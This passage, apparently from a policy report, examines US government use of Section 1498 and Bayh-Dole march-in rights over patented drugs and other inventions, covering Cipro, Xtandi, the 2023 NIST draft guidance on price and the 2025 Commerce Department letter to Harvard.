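These cases are good evidence that the government buys what it needs and argues about patents afterwards. They provide little evidence about savings, because the agencies were generally choosing equipment rather than looking for a cheaper copy of something already on sale.

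### Anthrax and the price of Cipro

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Officials wanted a stockpile of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold as Cipro. Bayer said it would need almost two years to make enough. Generic manufacturers thought they could make it in three months, but Bayer would not license its patent.

On October 16 Senator Charles Schumer called for the government to use Section 1498 and order generic copies. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first said, wrongly, that breaking the patent would be illegal. He later warned that he would go to Congress if Bayer did not meet his price, and he was reportedly ready to ask for a law exempting the government from paying Bayer damages. By October 25 Bayer had agreed to make far more of the drug and to charge the government 95 cents a pill or less.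 The government had been paying $1.83, and the wholesale price was $4.67.

Morten and Duan set out three accounts of how much a threat to the patent contributed to that 48 percent cut. Most commentators say that Thompson threatened to override the patent and Bayer gave in. Alex Azar, then the health department's chief lawyer, said that Thompson never threatened the patent and only told Bayer he was willing to ask Congress for authority to buy generics. Bayer's US chief, Helge Wehmeier, said that the price talks took less than ten minutes and involved no such pressure.

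The timing favours the first account. Bayer had refused to license anyone, and its response to the crisis had looked hesitant until Schumer spoke. It then spent $3 million on newspaper advertisements and lobbied hard about the importance of patents. In a 2002 financial filing, Bayer said that the American and Canadian governments had "contemplated compulsory licensing" of the drug. Azar's version does not fully contradict the first account either, because telling a company that the minister may ask Congress for power to buy generics is a warning.

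But besides making the threat, the government was now placing a huge order, and the law professor Richard Epstein argued at the time that any buyer of that size could have got a discount. Bayer also had its reputation to consider during a national emergency. Morten and Duan reply that the government was just as dominant a buyer of aircraft in 1917, and the patent owners still held out until it threatened condemnation. That is a fair answer to Epstein, but it doesn't show how much of the 88-cent reduction came from each of the threat, the size of the order and the bad publicity. Thompson's reported proposal was also much harsher than Section 1498, which would have required payment. The episode is therefore better evidence for the value of a credible threat than for that of the statute.

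In 2005, when governments feared a bird flu pandemic, Roche agreed to let at least nineteen contractors make its flu drug Tamiflu. The Congressional Research Service thought Section 1498 "may have played a role" in persuading the company.

### Proposals that went nowhere

Since then campaigners have repeatedly asked officials to use the power on expensive drugs, and officials have declined. In May 2015 Senator Bernie Sanders urged the Department of Veterans Affairs to use Section 1498 to "break the patents" on new hepatitis C medicines. The drugs cured most patients, but the first of them, Gilead's Sovaldi, had a list price of $84,000 for a twelve-week course. The statute fit this case more easily than most, because the department buys medicines itself and treats veterans in its own hospitals, but the department did not use it. By March 2016 it was offering treatment to every enrolled veteran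 with hepatitis C, after Congress had provided more money and prices had fallen. Rival drugs had also reached the market by then, so the lower prices are poor evidence that Sanders's proposal had an effect.

Louisiana considered a bolder version in 2017. A state cannot invoke Section 1498 itself, so Louisiana's health secretary, Rebekah Gee, would have had to persuade the federal government to authorize generic copies for prisoners and for patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The state negotiated instead, and in 2019 it signed a five-year agreement with a Gilead subsidiary that capped its yearly spending and let it receive as much of the drug as it needed.

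Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is an old, cheap drug, but companies held patents on devices that let untrained people give it. The price of a two-pack of one such device, the Evzio injector, rose from $690 in 2014 to about $4,500 by 2017. In 2018 the researchers Alex Wang and Aaron Kesselheim proposed using Section 1498 to lower the price. The administration did not use it, and at the end of that year Evzio's maker announced its own generic version at $178.

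In a 2019 radio interview Azar, by then health secretary, denied that American law gave anyone a right to "break patents". Yet in 2002 he had written that Section 1498 let the government buy patented products without a licence as long as it paid.

### Routine use, or only routine purchasing?

Morten and Duan see Azar's change of language as typical. They argue that Section 1498 was an ordinary tool until the Cipro affair, when Bayer's publicity and the administration's first reaction made it look extreme. Sean O'Connor, a law professor, agrees in *28 U.S.C. 1498 Is Not a Price Control Provision* that the statute is a standard purchasing tool, but he says that the Pentagon bought drugs in the 1950s and 1960s only for internal government use. He adds that none of those purchases supplied the public, even through government services, and that officials never used the statute for Cipro.

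The oxygen tubes and the later military equipment support Morten and Duan's claim that use of the power was ordinary. Their claim that unease about it is recent is weaker, because the Air Force was uneasy in 1958, Malloy said deliberate infringement over price was rare, and a committee of Philadelphia patent lawyers called the government's practice "a national scandal" in 1965. The courts and the Comptroller General had settled the law in the government's favour, but many people still objected to it.

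O'Connor is right about Cipro, since Bayer supplied the drug itself, and the failed proposals for hepatitis C and naloxone also fit his account. The Italian drugs fit it less well because, although they went mainly to the armed forces, the Veterans' Administration bought some too, and its patients were mostly private citizens receiving a government service. O'Connor says that nobody familiar with federal purchasing would expect lower prices from Section 1498, which is hard to reconcile with an offer 72 percent below the lowest American bid.

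His definition of government use is broader than his conclusion suggests, because it includes goods that the government distributes directly to the public outside the market. That would cover a federal stockpile of generic Cipro handed out after an attack, and arguably the free COVID-19 vaccines now at issue in the Federal Circuit. It would not cover a generic company selling Evzio copies to pharmacies, and no known American case covers such sales either.

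## How march-in rights work and why agencies have refused every request

March-in rights could let a generic company sell a federally funded drug to ordinary pharmacies and private patients, which Section 1498 probably does not allow. Agencies have received about a dozen march-in requests since 1980 and refused them all, according to *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by the federal audit office, GAO. Most of the requests were about the price of drugs or other medical technology.

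### The bargain in the Bayh-Dole Act

Before 1980, the funding agency generally owned the inventions it had paid for unless it granted a waiver. O'Connor, in *New York Times Recycles Discredited Positions on Government Patent Rights over Pharmaceuticals*, says that the government held tens of thousands of patents that nobody was turning into products, and that Congress thought universities and companies would do better. Haris Durrani's *Industrial Patent Law* (2026), a forthcoming law review article, disputes that government control had failed. Using the communications satellite as the main example, Durrani concludes that the government's powers over contractors' patents encouraged innovation and commercial use, and that officials gave up those powers largely because they believed companies' unsubstantiated warnings.

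The Bayh-Dole Act let universities, other nonprofit organizations and small businesses keep patents on their federally funded inventions, and in 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large companies the same way where the law allowed. In return, the U.S. Code (2012) requires recipients of the funding to tell the agency about each invention, decide within two years whether to keep it, apply for a patent on time, and state in the patent that the government supported the work. A university must also share royalties with the inventor and spend the rest of its income from the invention, after expenses, on research or education.

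The government's royalty-free licence lets an agency use an invention it funded, or have a contractor use it, "for or on behalf of the United States" anywhere in the world. The agency does not have to hold a hearing or show that the owner did anything wrong. As with Section 1498, people disagree about whose use counts. O'Connor thinks the government could use the licence to make drugs for its own employees, but not for the general public unless the country adopts a nationalized health system. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group behind several march-in petitions, reads the licence more broadly. Schouten, Cassedy and Love (2024), in *KEI Comment 2*, report that agencies have used the licence for research and in purchasing contracts, but never when patient or consumer groups asked them to.

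An agency can also take ownership of the patent if the recipient misses the deadline for disclosing the invention, choosing to keep it or applying for a patent. This resembles expropriation, except that the recipient agreed to it when it accepted the money. Agencies seem reluctant to enforce these duties. The owners of a key patent on the cancer drug Gleevec disclosed its federal funding 18 years after the patent was granted, too late for anyone to request a march-in. In 2018 KEI asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to take over a patent on the active ingredient of Sovaldi, the hepatitis C drug, because the patent did not mention federal grants. HHS had not answered six years later.

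### What an agency would have to do

Suppose again that university researchers invented the lead filter with a Department of Energy grant, that Larkfield has the exclusive licence, and that Brook wants to sell a cheaper version to households. The department must first establish that the filter is a subject invention, meaning the researchers conceived it or first made it work under the funding agreement.

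It can be difficult to tell whether a patent qualifies for march-in. GAO found that some patents that mention federal support would not qualify, for instance because the grant was mainly for education, while others that do not mention it may qualify. The department might have to search old publications and grant records. Owners may also dispute the connection to federal funding. According to Schouten and colleagues, the University of Pennsylvania argued that patents on the dosing of a drug were not subject inventions because the grant had paid for research infrastructure, although the grant's title named the drug.

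The department must then find that at least one of four conditions in the U.S. Code holds:

- The patent owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
- Action is necessary to meet health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy.
- Action is necessary to meet requirements for public use in federal regulations, and the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy them.
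- An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained such an agreement or a waiver.

The condition on public use is narrow. It would apply if a regulation required schools to install this particular filter and Larkfield refused to license the companies that had to supply it. "Practical application" is broader than it sounds. The Act defines it as making or using the invention so that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms", and most of the argument about drug prices is over the phrase "on reasonable terms".

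eCFR's *Exercise of march-in rights*, in the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the procedure. For the filter, it would go as follows:

1. The department writes to the university and asks for an informal consultation. If the university does not reply within 30 days, the department can go ahead without one. After a consultation, the department has 120 days to start formal proceedings or drop the matter.
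2. The department sends a formal notice to the university and Larkfield, giving its reasons and the field of use it has in mind. They have 30 days to object.
3. If they raise a genuine dispute over important facts, an official holds a hearing. They can bring lawyers, call witnesses and question the department's witnesses. Nobody from the public, including Brook, can attend while they give evidence about their efforts to get the filter used.
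4. Both sides have 30 days to comment on the official's findings. The head of the department, or a delegate, must decide within 90 days of the end of fact-finding, or of any later oral argument. If the department misses the deadline, the case ends, and it cannot march in on the same facts and reasons again.
5. The university or Larkfield can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims within 60 days.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, these steps take about nine months, plus the time for the hearing and appeal. The time limit for the consultation stage used to be shorter. In 1997, agencies had 60 days to decide after receiving the owner's comments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the regulations, revised this stage in March 2023. NIST's *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023) records that some people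 feared the consultation would become adversarial, while others wanted exclusive licensees to be allowed to attend.

During an appeal, the statute suspends the agency's decision only if it rests on practical application or public use, but the regulation suspends any decision against the owner. Brook might therefore have to wait for the courts even if the department had found an urgent health need. NIST could presumably narrow the regulation to match the statute without new legislation.

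Brook can ask the department to march in but cannot force it to. The Senate committee that reported on the bill expected most cases to begin with complaints from outsiders, but it said march-in was a remedy for the government and gave competitors no right to sue.

### CellPro and Fabrazyme: requests about supply

The earliest known petition came from CellPro, which sold the only device approved in the United States for separating stem cells from bone marrow before a transplant. Johns Hopkins University held the underlying patents, and Baxter Healthcare had the rights to therapeutic uses. The work behind the patents had received funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research and part of HHS. After a Delaware court found that CellPro had infringed, the company asked HHS in March 1997 to march in so that patients would not lose the device.

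NIH refused in August. In its *Determination in the Case of Petition of CellPro, Inc*, it found that Baxter had achieved practical application because it was already selling its device abroad, testing it in American hospitals and seeking approval to sell it in the United States. NIH also found no unmet health need. Hopkins and Baxter had changed the injunction they were seeking so that CellPro could continue selling until three months after a licensed alternative was approved. CellPro said the terms would put it out of business, since they required it to give Baxter 60 percent of its additional profit from the infringing sales. But NIH relied on the court's view that a shutdown was unlikely, and on Baxter's promise to install its own device free of charge wherever CellPro withdrew.

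The decision was reasonable as far as patients were concerned, because they could still get the device. NIH also pointed out that CellPro had turned down a licence, and it was wary of "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single company". It worried that a march-in could make investors less willing to invest in other federally funded medical inventions.

Genzyme made Fabrazyme, a drug for the rare inherited disorder Fabry disease, under an exclusive licence from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine. A virus disrupted production and caused a shortage, so American patients received reduced doses. In August 2010, three of them petitioned NIH to let other companies make the drug.

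NIH refused the request that December, saying another company would need years of clinical studies and regulatory approval before it could sell a version, according to BioCentury's *Genzyme, National Institutes of Health metabolic news*. It also cited the exclusive rights in Genzyme's test data, which a march-in would not remove, as KEI (2012) noted. But it required Genzyme and Mount Sinai to report every month on supplies, and to tell NIH within two business days if anyone asked for a licence. NIH (2013) closed the case after two years of reports, when American patients were back on full doses and no company had asked for a licence.

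KEI complained that NIH had denied the patients a hearing and set too high a barrier by inviting a new petition only from a company that could prove it was able to market a product. The lack of applicants is only weak evidence for NIH's view that a licence would not have helped, because companies had little reason to prepare for a licence that NIH had just declined to order.

### Norvir, Xtandi and "reasonable terms"

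In late 2003 Abbott Laboratories raised the price of its HIV drug Norvir from $1.71 to $8.57 a day, CBS News reported. Doctors used Norvir mainly to strengthen the effect of other HIV drugs, including those of Abbott's competitors. Abbott had developed it partly with federal money, so members of Congress and campaigners asked NIH to march in.

NIH held a public meeting in May 2004. Bayh (2004), the former senator who had sponsored the Act with Bob Dole, disputed at the meeting that it lets NIH control prices, though he took no position on Norvir itself. NIH refused the request that summer. NIH's *In the Case of Norvir Manufactured by Abbott Laboratories, Inc* reasoned that the drug had reached practical application because it had been on the market for eight years, and that nobody had shown an unmet health need. It called march-in "not an appropriate means of controlling prices", and left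 pricing to Congress and the complaint about competition to the Federal Trade Commission.

NIH also refused a petition that year over Xalatan, a glaucoma drug. In 2012 KEI and three other groups petitioned again over Norvir and proposed a general rule that NIH presume an American price unreasonable if it was higher than the price in seven of the ten largest high-income economies, or 10 percent above the price in comparison countries. NIH rejected the rule in its *Determination in the Case of Norvir Manufactured by AbbVie* (2013) because it thought prices could not be compared without considering each country's whole health system. AbbVie, which had taken over the drug from Abbott, was also giving it free to patients without prescription insurance. NIH also declined to use the government licence, saying it was a research institution, not a drug manufacturer.

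Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, gave campaigners their strongest case. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles discovered it with NIH and Army grants, and Astellas and Pfizer sold it. The list price was $129,000 a year when KEI and the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment petitioned in January 2016 (Johnson 2016, *NIH won't cut price of taxpayer-funded prostate cancer drug*). A supporter of march-in told GAO that by 2022 the drug cost some Americans about $190,000 a year, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other high-income countries. Medicare spent more than $7.8 billion on it between 2018 and 2022, according to *Public Patent Powers*.

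NIH refused in June 2016, and the Army refused that August. NIH relied largely on the lack of evidence of a shortage. KEI's *NIH to taxpayers* replied that the government licence does not depend on a shortage. Prostate cancer patients filed another petition in 2019 and again in November 2021. NIH (2023) rejected it on March 21, 2023, noting that more than 200,000 patients had taken the drug between 2012 and 2021. It added that a march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the "remaining patent life and the lengthy administrative process". The health secretary upheld the refusal in February 2024. In June 2025, KEI again asked HHS to authorize generic versions, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), which defends the Act, wrote to oppose the request.

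NIH's decisions on Norvir and Xtandi depend on treating a drug as available on reasonable terms if doctors can prescribe it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024), campaigners say that an unaffordable drug is not available "on reasonable terms", while their opponents say that Congress never meant the Act to control prices. O'Connor instead reads "reasonable terms" as the terms that the patent owner offers to manufacturers.

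O'Connor's reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which requires the benefits to be available to the public. NIH's reading makes the words "on reasonable terms" redundant, because it treats manufacture, availability and use as enough. In NIH's favor, the Act never mentions price or explains how to judge one, which would be an odd way for Congress to create such an important power. Bayh's recollection also supports NIH, but courts generally give little weight to what a sponsor says about a law more than twenty years later.

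No court has ruled on the question, and officials have not always read the text as preventing them from considering price. HHS (2024), in the letter upholding the Xtandi refusal, said it needed to evaluate how price might contribute to a march-in decision, and the 2023 draft guidance would have let agencies consider it. So NIH had a respectable reason, based on the wording, to refuse these petitions, but it was not required to refuse them.

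### Would a march-in have lowered the price?

NIH's concern about timing was reasonable. The Xtandi patents were due to expire between May 2026 and August 2027, so the last one had less than four and a half years left when NIH refused. A hearing and an appeal could have used up much of that time, especially since a decision based on practical application would have been suspended until the appeal ended.

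But NIH caused much of the delay itself. It took 16 months to answer the 2021 petition, and when KEI first asked in January 2016, the last patent had more than eleven years left. KEI's *Cancer patients file administrative appeal on NIH rejection of Xtandi march-in petition* (2023) made a similar complaint about the petition first filed in 2019. The Petrie-Flom Center's *How Soon Could President Biden Enable Generic Competition to Xtandi* (2023) argued that generic competition could still come quickly. The Food and Drug Administration had already approved a generic version, so the obstacle in the Fabrazyme case did not apply. Medicare spent an average of nearly $1.6 billion a year on Xtandi, so even one year of generic competition could have saved it hundreds of millions of dollars.

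A more general obstacle is that a march-in licence covers only federally funded patents, and many products have other patents too. In 2013 the six federally funded patents on Norvir had expired or were about to, but AbbVie had eleven others, and those on the tablet ran until 2025. Schouten and colleagues found that, of 56 drugs with at least one patent that disclosed federal rights, roughly four in five also had patents that did not. The gene therapy Zolgensma initially depended on four groups of patents, one of which belonged to a French charity and was not subject to the Act.

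Patents without federal rights do not always matter, because some cover only one form of a drug or one use. Waiting can also make the problem worse, because companies can add more of these patents. At the time of the 2004 decision, Abbott had listed only five patents on its Norvir capsules with the drug regulator, and four of them disclosed federal rights. Xtandi's only listed patent without federal rights covers a tablet formulation and dates from December 2023, nine months after NIH refused the petition. Mixed patents are therefore a good reason to expect little from march-in for many drugs, but they do not explain the Xtandi refusal.

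Schouten and colleagues suggest that an agency march in on the federally funded patents and use Section 1498 for the others. That could work for drugs the government buys for its own programmes. It would not help Brook or a generic drug company sell to private customers if another essential patent blocked them.

### Fear of using the power, and the value of keeping it

NIH has raised its worry about investors in its decisions since CellPro. A company like Larkfield may spend years and a lot of money turning a university invention into a product. It would spend less, or avoid university inventions, if it expected the government to license a competitor as soon as the product succeeded. In 2004 NIH warned that directing the price of one drug could affect the market for every product developed under the Act.

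The argument is plausible, but GAO notes that no direct evidence supports it because no agency has ever marched in. Durrani's history of satellites is some evidence against it. But that history may not be a good guide to medicines, because drug companies usually pay for clinical trials themselves and need to recover the cost from sales. How often an agency would march in also matters. Licensing generic copies of one drug with an extreme price would probably frighten investors less than a policy of reviewing the price of every federally funded product.

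Some people think march-in is effective as a threat. Officials at NIH, NASA and the Defense Department told GAO so in 2009, and several people GAO interviewed for its 2026 report agreed. The petitions about supply give this view some support. Baxter promised to replace CellPro's devices for free, and NIH said it would hold Baxter to the promise. During the Fabrazyme shortage, Mount Sinai won an injunction in Germany against Shire, which sold a competing drug there. According to a KEI timeline, NIH made Mount Sinai delay enforcing the injunction until the shortage was over. KEI was one of NIH's harshest critics in that case, which makes its account more credible.

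There is much less evidence that the threat of march-in affects prices. NIH noted in 2013 that the price of Norvir had not risen since 2003, but the fivefold increase remained in place. Xtandi's price rose after the 2016 refusal, and GAO puts its cost without insurance at as much as $178,000 a year. Bayer had reason to take the government seriously over Cipro in 2001, when the health secretary was talking about going to Congress. But Astellas could see from NIH's decisions since 2004 that the agency did not think march-in was for lowering prices.

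## The 2023 draft guidance on price and the 2025 action against Harvard

No court has decided whether an agency may march in because a product costs too much. NIST proposed an answer twice in three years, first ruling out price as the only reason and then listing it as one factor among several, but neither version took effect. In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to march in against Harvard, for stated reasons unrelated to price.

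### From ruling price out to weighing it

In 2019 NIST reported that universities, companies and others wanted to know whether agencies could use march-in rights to control prices. On January 4, 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, NIST proposed a regulation barring agencies from marching in "exclusively" because of "the business decisions of the contractor" about pricing. The contractor is whoever received the federal money, often a university.

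NIST received more than 81,000 comments, which its slides sort into three groups (NIST, 2023). One group opposed the change because they wanted agencies to march in over prices, another supported it, and the third thought it was too weak. The third group asked NIST to delete "exclusively", so that price could not count even as one reason among several. They also wanted to delete "of the contractor", presumably because the company that sets the price is often a licensee.

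In July 2021 President Biden told NIST to consider dropping the provision. NIST left it out of the final rule, which it published on March 24, 2023, three days after NIH refused the last Xtandi petition. NIST promised instead to develop a framework for march-in decisions.

GAO points out that the framework's position on price did not conflict with the 2021 proposal, since price can be one factor without being the only one. But the 2021 provision would have been a binding regulation, so a company could have used it to challenge a march-in based on price alone. The framework was only guidance, which agencies could have ignored.

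### Three questions and eight examples

Officials from ten agencies helped to write the framework, which appeared in December as NIST's *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023). It set out three questions for an agency:

1. Does the Bayh-Dole Act cover the invention?
2. Does one of the four statutory conditions apply?
3. Would marching in serve the Act's aims, including encouraging innovation and giving the public access to it?

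Most of the draft concerned the second question. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), price could count under two of the conditions, practical application and health or safety needs. For practical application, the agency would consider whether the price or other terms might "unreasonably limit availability of the invention to the public". The health and safety test was harder to meet, because the agency would consider whether the price was "extreme, unjustified, and exploitative of a health or safety need". An agency could consider the price a company had charged from the start, as well as a sudden increase after a disaster.

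Suppose Larkfield tripled the price of its lead filter a week after a city found lead in its water. The Department of Energy could fairly easily call that exploitative. If Larkfield had always charged a high price and there was no emergency, the department would probably have to decide whether the price was unreasonable under the first test, and the draft included no method for deciding that.

This was still a clear break with NIH's reading of "reasonable terms". But the draft did not define an unreasonable price. The director of KEI criticised it for not using prices in other countries as a measure. NIH had rejected such a rule in 2013.

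Only two of the draft's eight hypothetical cases discussed price, one about a water purification technology and the other about respiratory masks, both in a public health emergency. Three other cases concerned drug development, but none of them discussed price as a reason to march in, which GAO found notable because most of the public argument had been about drug prices. The draft would have let an official consider price in a petition like the one on Xtandi without giving an example of how to do it.

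### What the comments show

NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, and about 91 percent supported the draft. That figure is a poor guide to public opinion. GAO found that 98 percent of the comments copied one of nine templates, and that one template supporting the draft accounted for 42,587 comments. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 (64 percent) supported the draft.

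All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft, although a group representing university students and recent graduates supported it. More than half of the universities said that companies might stop licensing their federally funded inventions. Sixteen warned that drug prices could even rise, in some cases because companies would develop fewer drugs from university research.

The agencies disagreed too. GAO questioned officials at four departments that had helped to write the draft: Defense, Energy, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. Some objected to including price because they thought it would make federally funded inventions harder to commercialise. Others said that agreeing to the draft did not mean an agency agreed with every part of it.

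NIST revised the text after the comments and again in August 2024, after other agencies and the White House's National Economic Council raised objections and suggested changes. In December 2025, its officials told GAO that they had no timetable for a final version. They said there was too little consensus, and that the change of administration in January had made them reconsider what to do next.

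The Bayh-Dole Coalition asked President Trump in March 2025 to reverse the draft. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reported that it was still in place that October. By early December 2026, the administration had neither published a final version nor formally withdrawn the draft.

Without a binding rule, agencies can still consider price if they think the Act allows it, or refuse to, as NIH has done since 2004. Only Congress or a court could permanently settle whether the Act allows it.

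### How many drugs could it have affected?

Three studies published after the draft tried to count the drugs that a march-in could reach. Each searched drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration for "government-interest patents", which disclose federal funding. The Congressional Research Service and researchers at HHS counted drugs with such patents still in force. Lisa Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, and Bhaven Sampat looked back at new drugs approved since 1985. The figures below come from GAO's summary.

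| Study | What it examined | At least one government-interest patent | Only government-interest patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service (February 2024) | Approved drugs with unexpired patents | 39 drugs | No estimate |
| HHS researchers (December 2024) | Approved drugs with unexpired patents | 39 drugs, sold as 63 products | 13 products |
| Ouellette and Sampat (2024) | 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 | 68 drugs | 18 drugs |

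The HHS study counted each strength and form of a drug as a separate product, so its 13 products represent fewer than 13 drugs. Ouellette and Sampat's 18 drugs include some approved decades ago, so 18 is not the number of current candidates.

The counts are probably too low in some respects. All three studies covered only chemical drugs, so they left out biological medicines such as antibodies and vaccines. They also missed patents whose owners had failed to disclose federal money. Ouellette and Sampat assumed that a march-in could lower a drug's price to the generic level only if every patent in force was federally funded. That is a cautious assumption, since a generic company can sometimes avoid a patent on one type of tablet.

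In another respect the counts are too high, because some of the patents would not qualify for march-in.

Even with generous corrections, march-in would affect a small minority of drugs. But Xtandi alone cost Medicare billions, so the number of drugs is a poor measure of the possible savings. Two people GAO interviewed said march-in would not solve the problem of drug prices but could be valuable to patients who take the affected drugs.

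### Would it have deterred investment?

Opponents of the draft argued that it could do much damage even though so few drugs were at stake, because the Act covers every field of technology and investors in all of them would have to consider the risk. GAO found 129,643 patents that disclosed federal support among those filed from 2000 to 2024. More than a third were in medical and biomedical technologies, and the others included measurement, electrical machinery, optics and computing.

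This extended NIH's old worry about investors beyond medicines. Thirty-two of the university comments said that start-ups and small businesses would be especially exposed, and several pointed to those that rely on venture capital.

The draft's vagueness strengthened this objection, because an investor could not predict what price would be safe. A benchmark based on foreign prices, as KEI wanted, would have reduced that uncertainty, but it might also have lowered prices, which investors would not have wanted.

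Because the government has never used its march-in rights, the best evidence comes from the years before the Bayh-Dole Act. By 1978 the government had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 30,000 patents it owned, and drug companies would not pay for clinical trials without exclusive rights, according to *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

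This is a reason to think that exclusive licences matter, at least for drugs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of the draft guidance, because universities would still have owned their patents and granted exclusive licences under it. The 5 percent figure also doesn't show how many of the 30,000 inventions were worth developing.

GAO adds that fewer licences would not necessarily mean less innovation. One study it cites found that firms without patents produce more than half of product innovation. Some scholars argue that exclusive licences slow research because they keep other scientists from using new discoveries. Zhang cites a 2018 article that makes this argument about biomedicine, but the argument is also a theory.

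University licences already carry some risk for companies. University officials told GAO that they set deadlines for developing an invention and end the licence if the company misses them. But a company could not plan for an undefined limit on its prices as easily as it can for a deadline. Even so, the evidence does not show that one or two march-ins on extremely expensive drugs would damage investment in an unrelated field such as optics.

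### The letter to Harvard

In a letter to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, on August 8, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused the university of breaking its obligations under the Bayh-Dole Act. The administration was already in a much larger dispute with Harvard. In April it had frozen the university's federal funding, alleging among other things that Harvard had failed to deal with antisemitism on campus, and Harvard had sued.

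According to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents*, Lutnick alleged that Harvard had missed deadlines for disclosing inventions and choosing to keep them, neglected the preference for American manufacturing, and not taken effective steps to get inventions into use. He demanded a list of every patent that had come from federal research grants and proof that Harvard had complied with the Act. The law firm WSGR gives the deadline for responding as September 5, four weeks after the letter.

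The letter invoked two powers. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, Lutnick wrote that the department was starting to grant other parties licences to Harvard's patents, which is march-in, and that it would "take title" where Harvard had missed a deadline. Taking title was the more serious threat, since Harvard would lose the patent. It could also be easier to justify, because a missed deadline is simpler to prove than a failure to develop an invention. An institution has two months to tell the agency about an invention after the inventor reports it, and WSGR warns that correcting the paperwork later may not remove the risk.

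The letter did not follow the required march-in procedure. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, but Lutnick asked about all of Harvard's federally funded patents, whichever agency had paid. The procedure also requires an informal consultation and then formal notice, but he announced that the process of granting licences had already begun and asked Harvard to prove it had done nothing wrong.

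Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory" and that the motive seemed political. She also doubted that losing patents would hurt Harvard much, since many universities make no money from theirs. Justin Mendoza, who campaigns for cheaper medicines and supports march-in over drug prices, thought the letter was an abuse of the Act because it was so vague. He would have accepted a case about a particular drug that was overpriced or in short supply.

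A review of Harvard's compliance was not improper in itself. Agencies have been lax about the Act's deadlines, and even the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which criticised the letter, accepted that the government has a duty to enforce them. It argued that enforcement should follow the law and apply to everyone equally. A review of one university during a political dispute is hard to defend by that standard.

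Harvard disputed the allegations. The law firm Quarles concluded in *March-In Rights Revisited* that no funding agency appeared to have started march-in proceedings, and GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever used the power. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had licensed a Harvard patent or taken title to one. Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn the letter or announced the result of its review, so the threat remains, with no known legal decision to support it.

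The letter also led to disagreement about how easily investors are scared off. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board, told Higher Ed Dive that businesses should be concerned and that acting on the threat would set a precedent for later administrations. WSGR, which advises technology and life-science companies, thought a "profound commercial effect" unlikely, reasoning that very few products on the market depend only on federally funded inventions and that owners can appeal. Both reasons apply equally to the price guidance.

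In a 2024 op-ed, Paul Dabbar, now Lutnick's deputy, and Ted Garrish, now an assistant energy secretary, proposed using march-in rights to stop Chinese entities from misappropriating federally funded discoveries, according to Zhang. It is not obvious how that would work, because march-in lets more people use a patent but does not stop anyone from using it.

### A share of the income instead

A month after the letter, Lutnick proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from federally funded patents. He told Axios that he would start with a few universities and then make a "master deal" for the rest. He said that with the money "our social security system will be paid for" and the country would no longer run $2 trillion deficits.

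The sums are far too small for that. Universities and colleges received about $42 billion in federal money for basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. Even if they earned that much from patents every year, half of it would cover only about 1 percent of a $2 trillion deficit.

The plan also has a legal problem, because the Act already prescribes how universities use their patent income. *Physics Today* concluded that a federal share of that income would seemingly violate the Act. Congress could change the law, but the AAU, an association of research universities, has urged it not to in *Taxing University Licensing Revenue is a Tax against U.S. Innovation and Growth*.

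Commerce tried a narrower version without waiting for Congress. In a funding call on September 24, 2025, NIST warned that it might require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue with the department "to ensure a return on investment to the government". Asking for a share before awarding a grant is fairer than claiming one afterwards, since a university can decline the grant. But an agency cannot use a grant agreement to override a statute, so the same legal objection could apply to inventions that the Act covers.

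Opponents again predicted that companies would license fewer inventions. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) replied to Lutnick that Congress had considered a similar idea when it wrote the Act, but dropped it after agencies concluded that it would deter licensing. The Coalition later surveyed its members, who have a stake in the answer, and every respondent said that royalty sharing would not raise more money for taxpayers than the current system.

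Stephen Ezell, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimated that the government already collects 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half of university royalties. This is an argument against the plan only if revenue sharing would shrink the businesses that pay those taxes.

Two lawyers, Chan and Tierney (2026), defend the proposal in *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*. They suggest that a carefully designed share of royalties might strengthen patent enforcement as well as give the public a return. They may be right about enforcement, because a government that received royalties would have a reason to help universities collect them.

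That incentive could conflict with the purpose of march-in. Patent royalties are often a percentage of sales, so a government that took half of them would earn more if the drug were expensive and lose income if it licensed a generic competitor. Taking a share of royalties would not lower the price patients pay or give a rival like Brook the right to make the product.

The idea was still being discussed in late 2026, although no general federal share appears to have taken effect. In October, Joseph Allen, the Coalition's executive director, argued against a related suggestion that the government should run its research funding like a venture fund. He called it "a profoundly bad idea" in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026).

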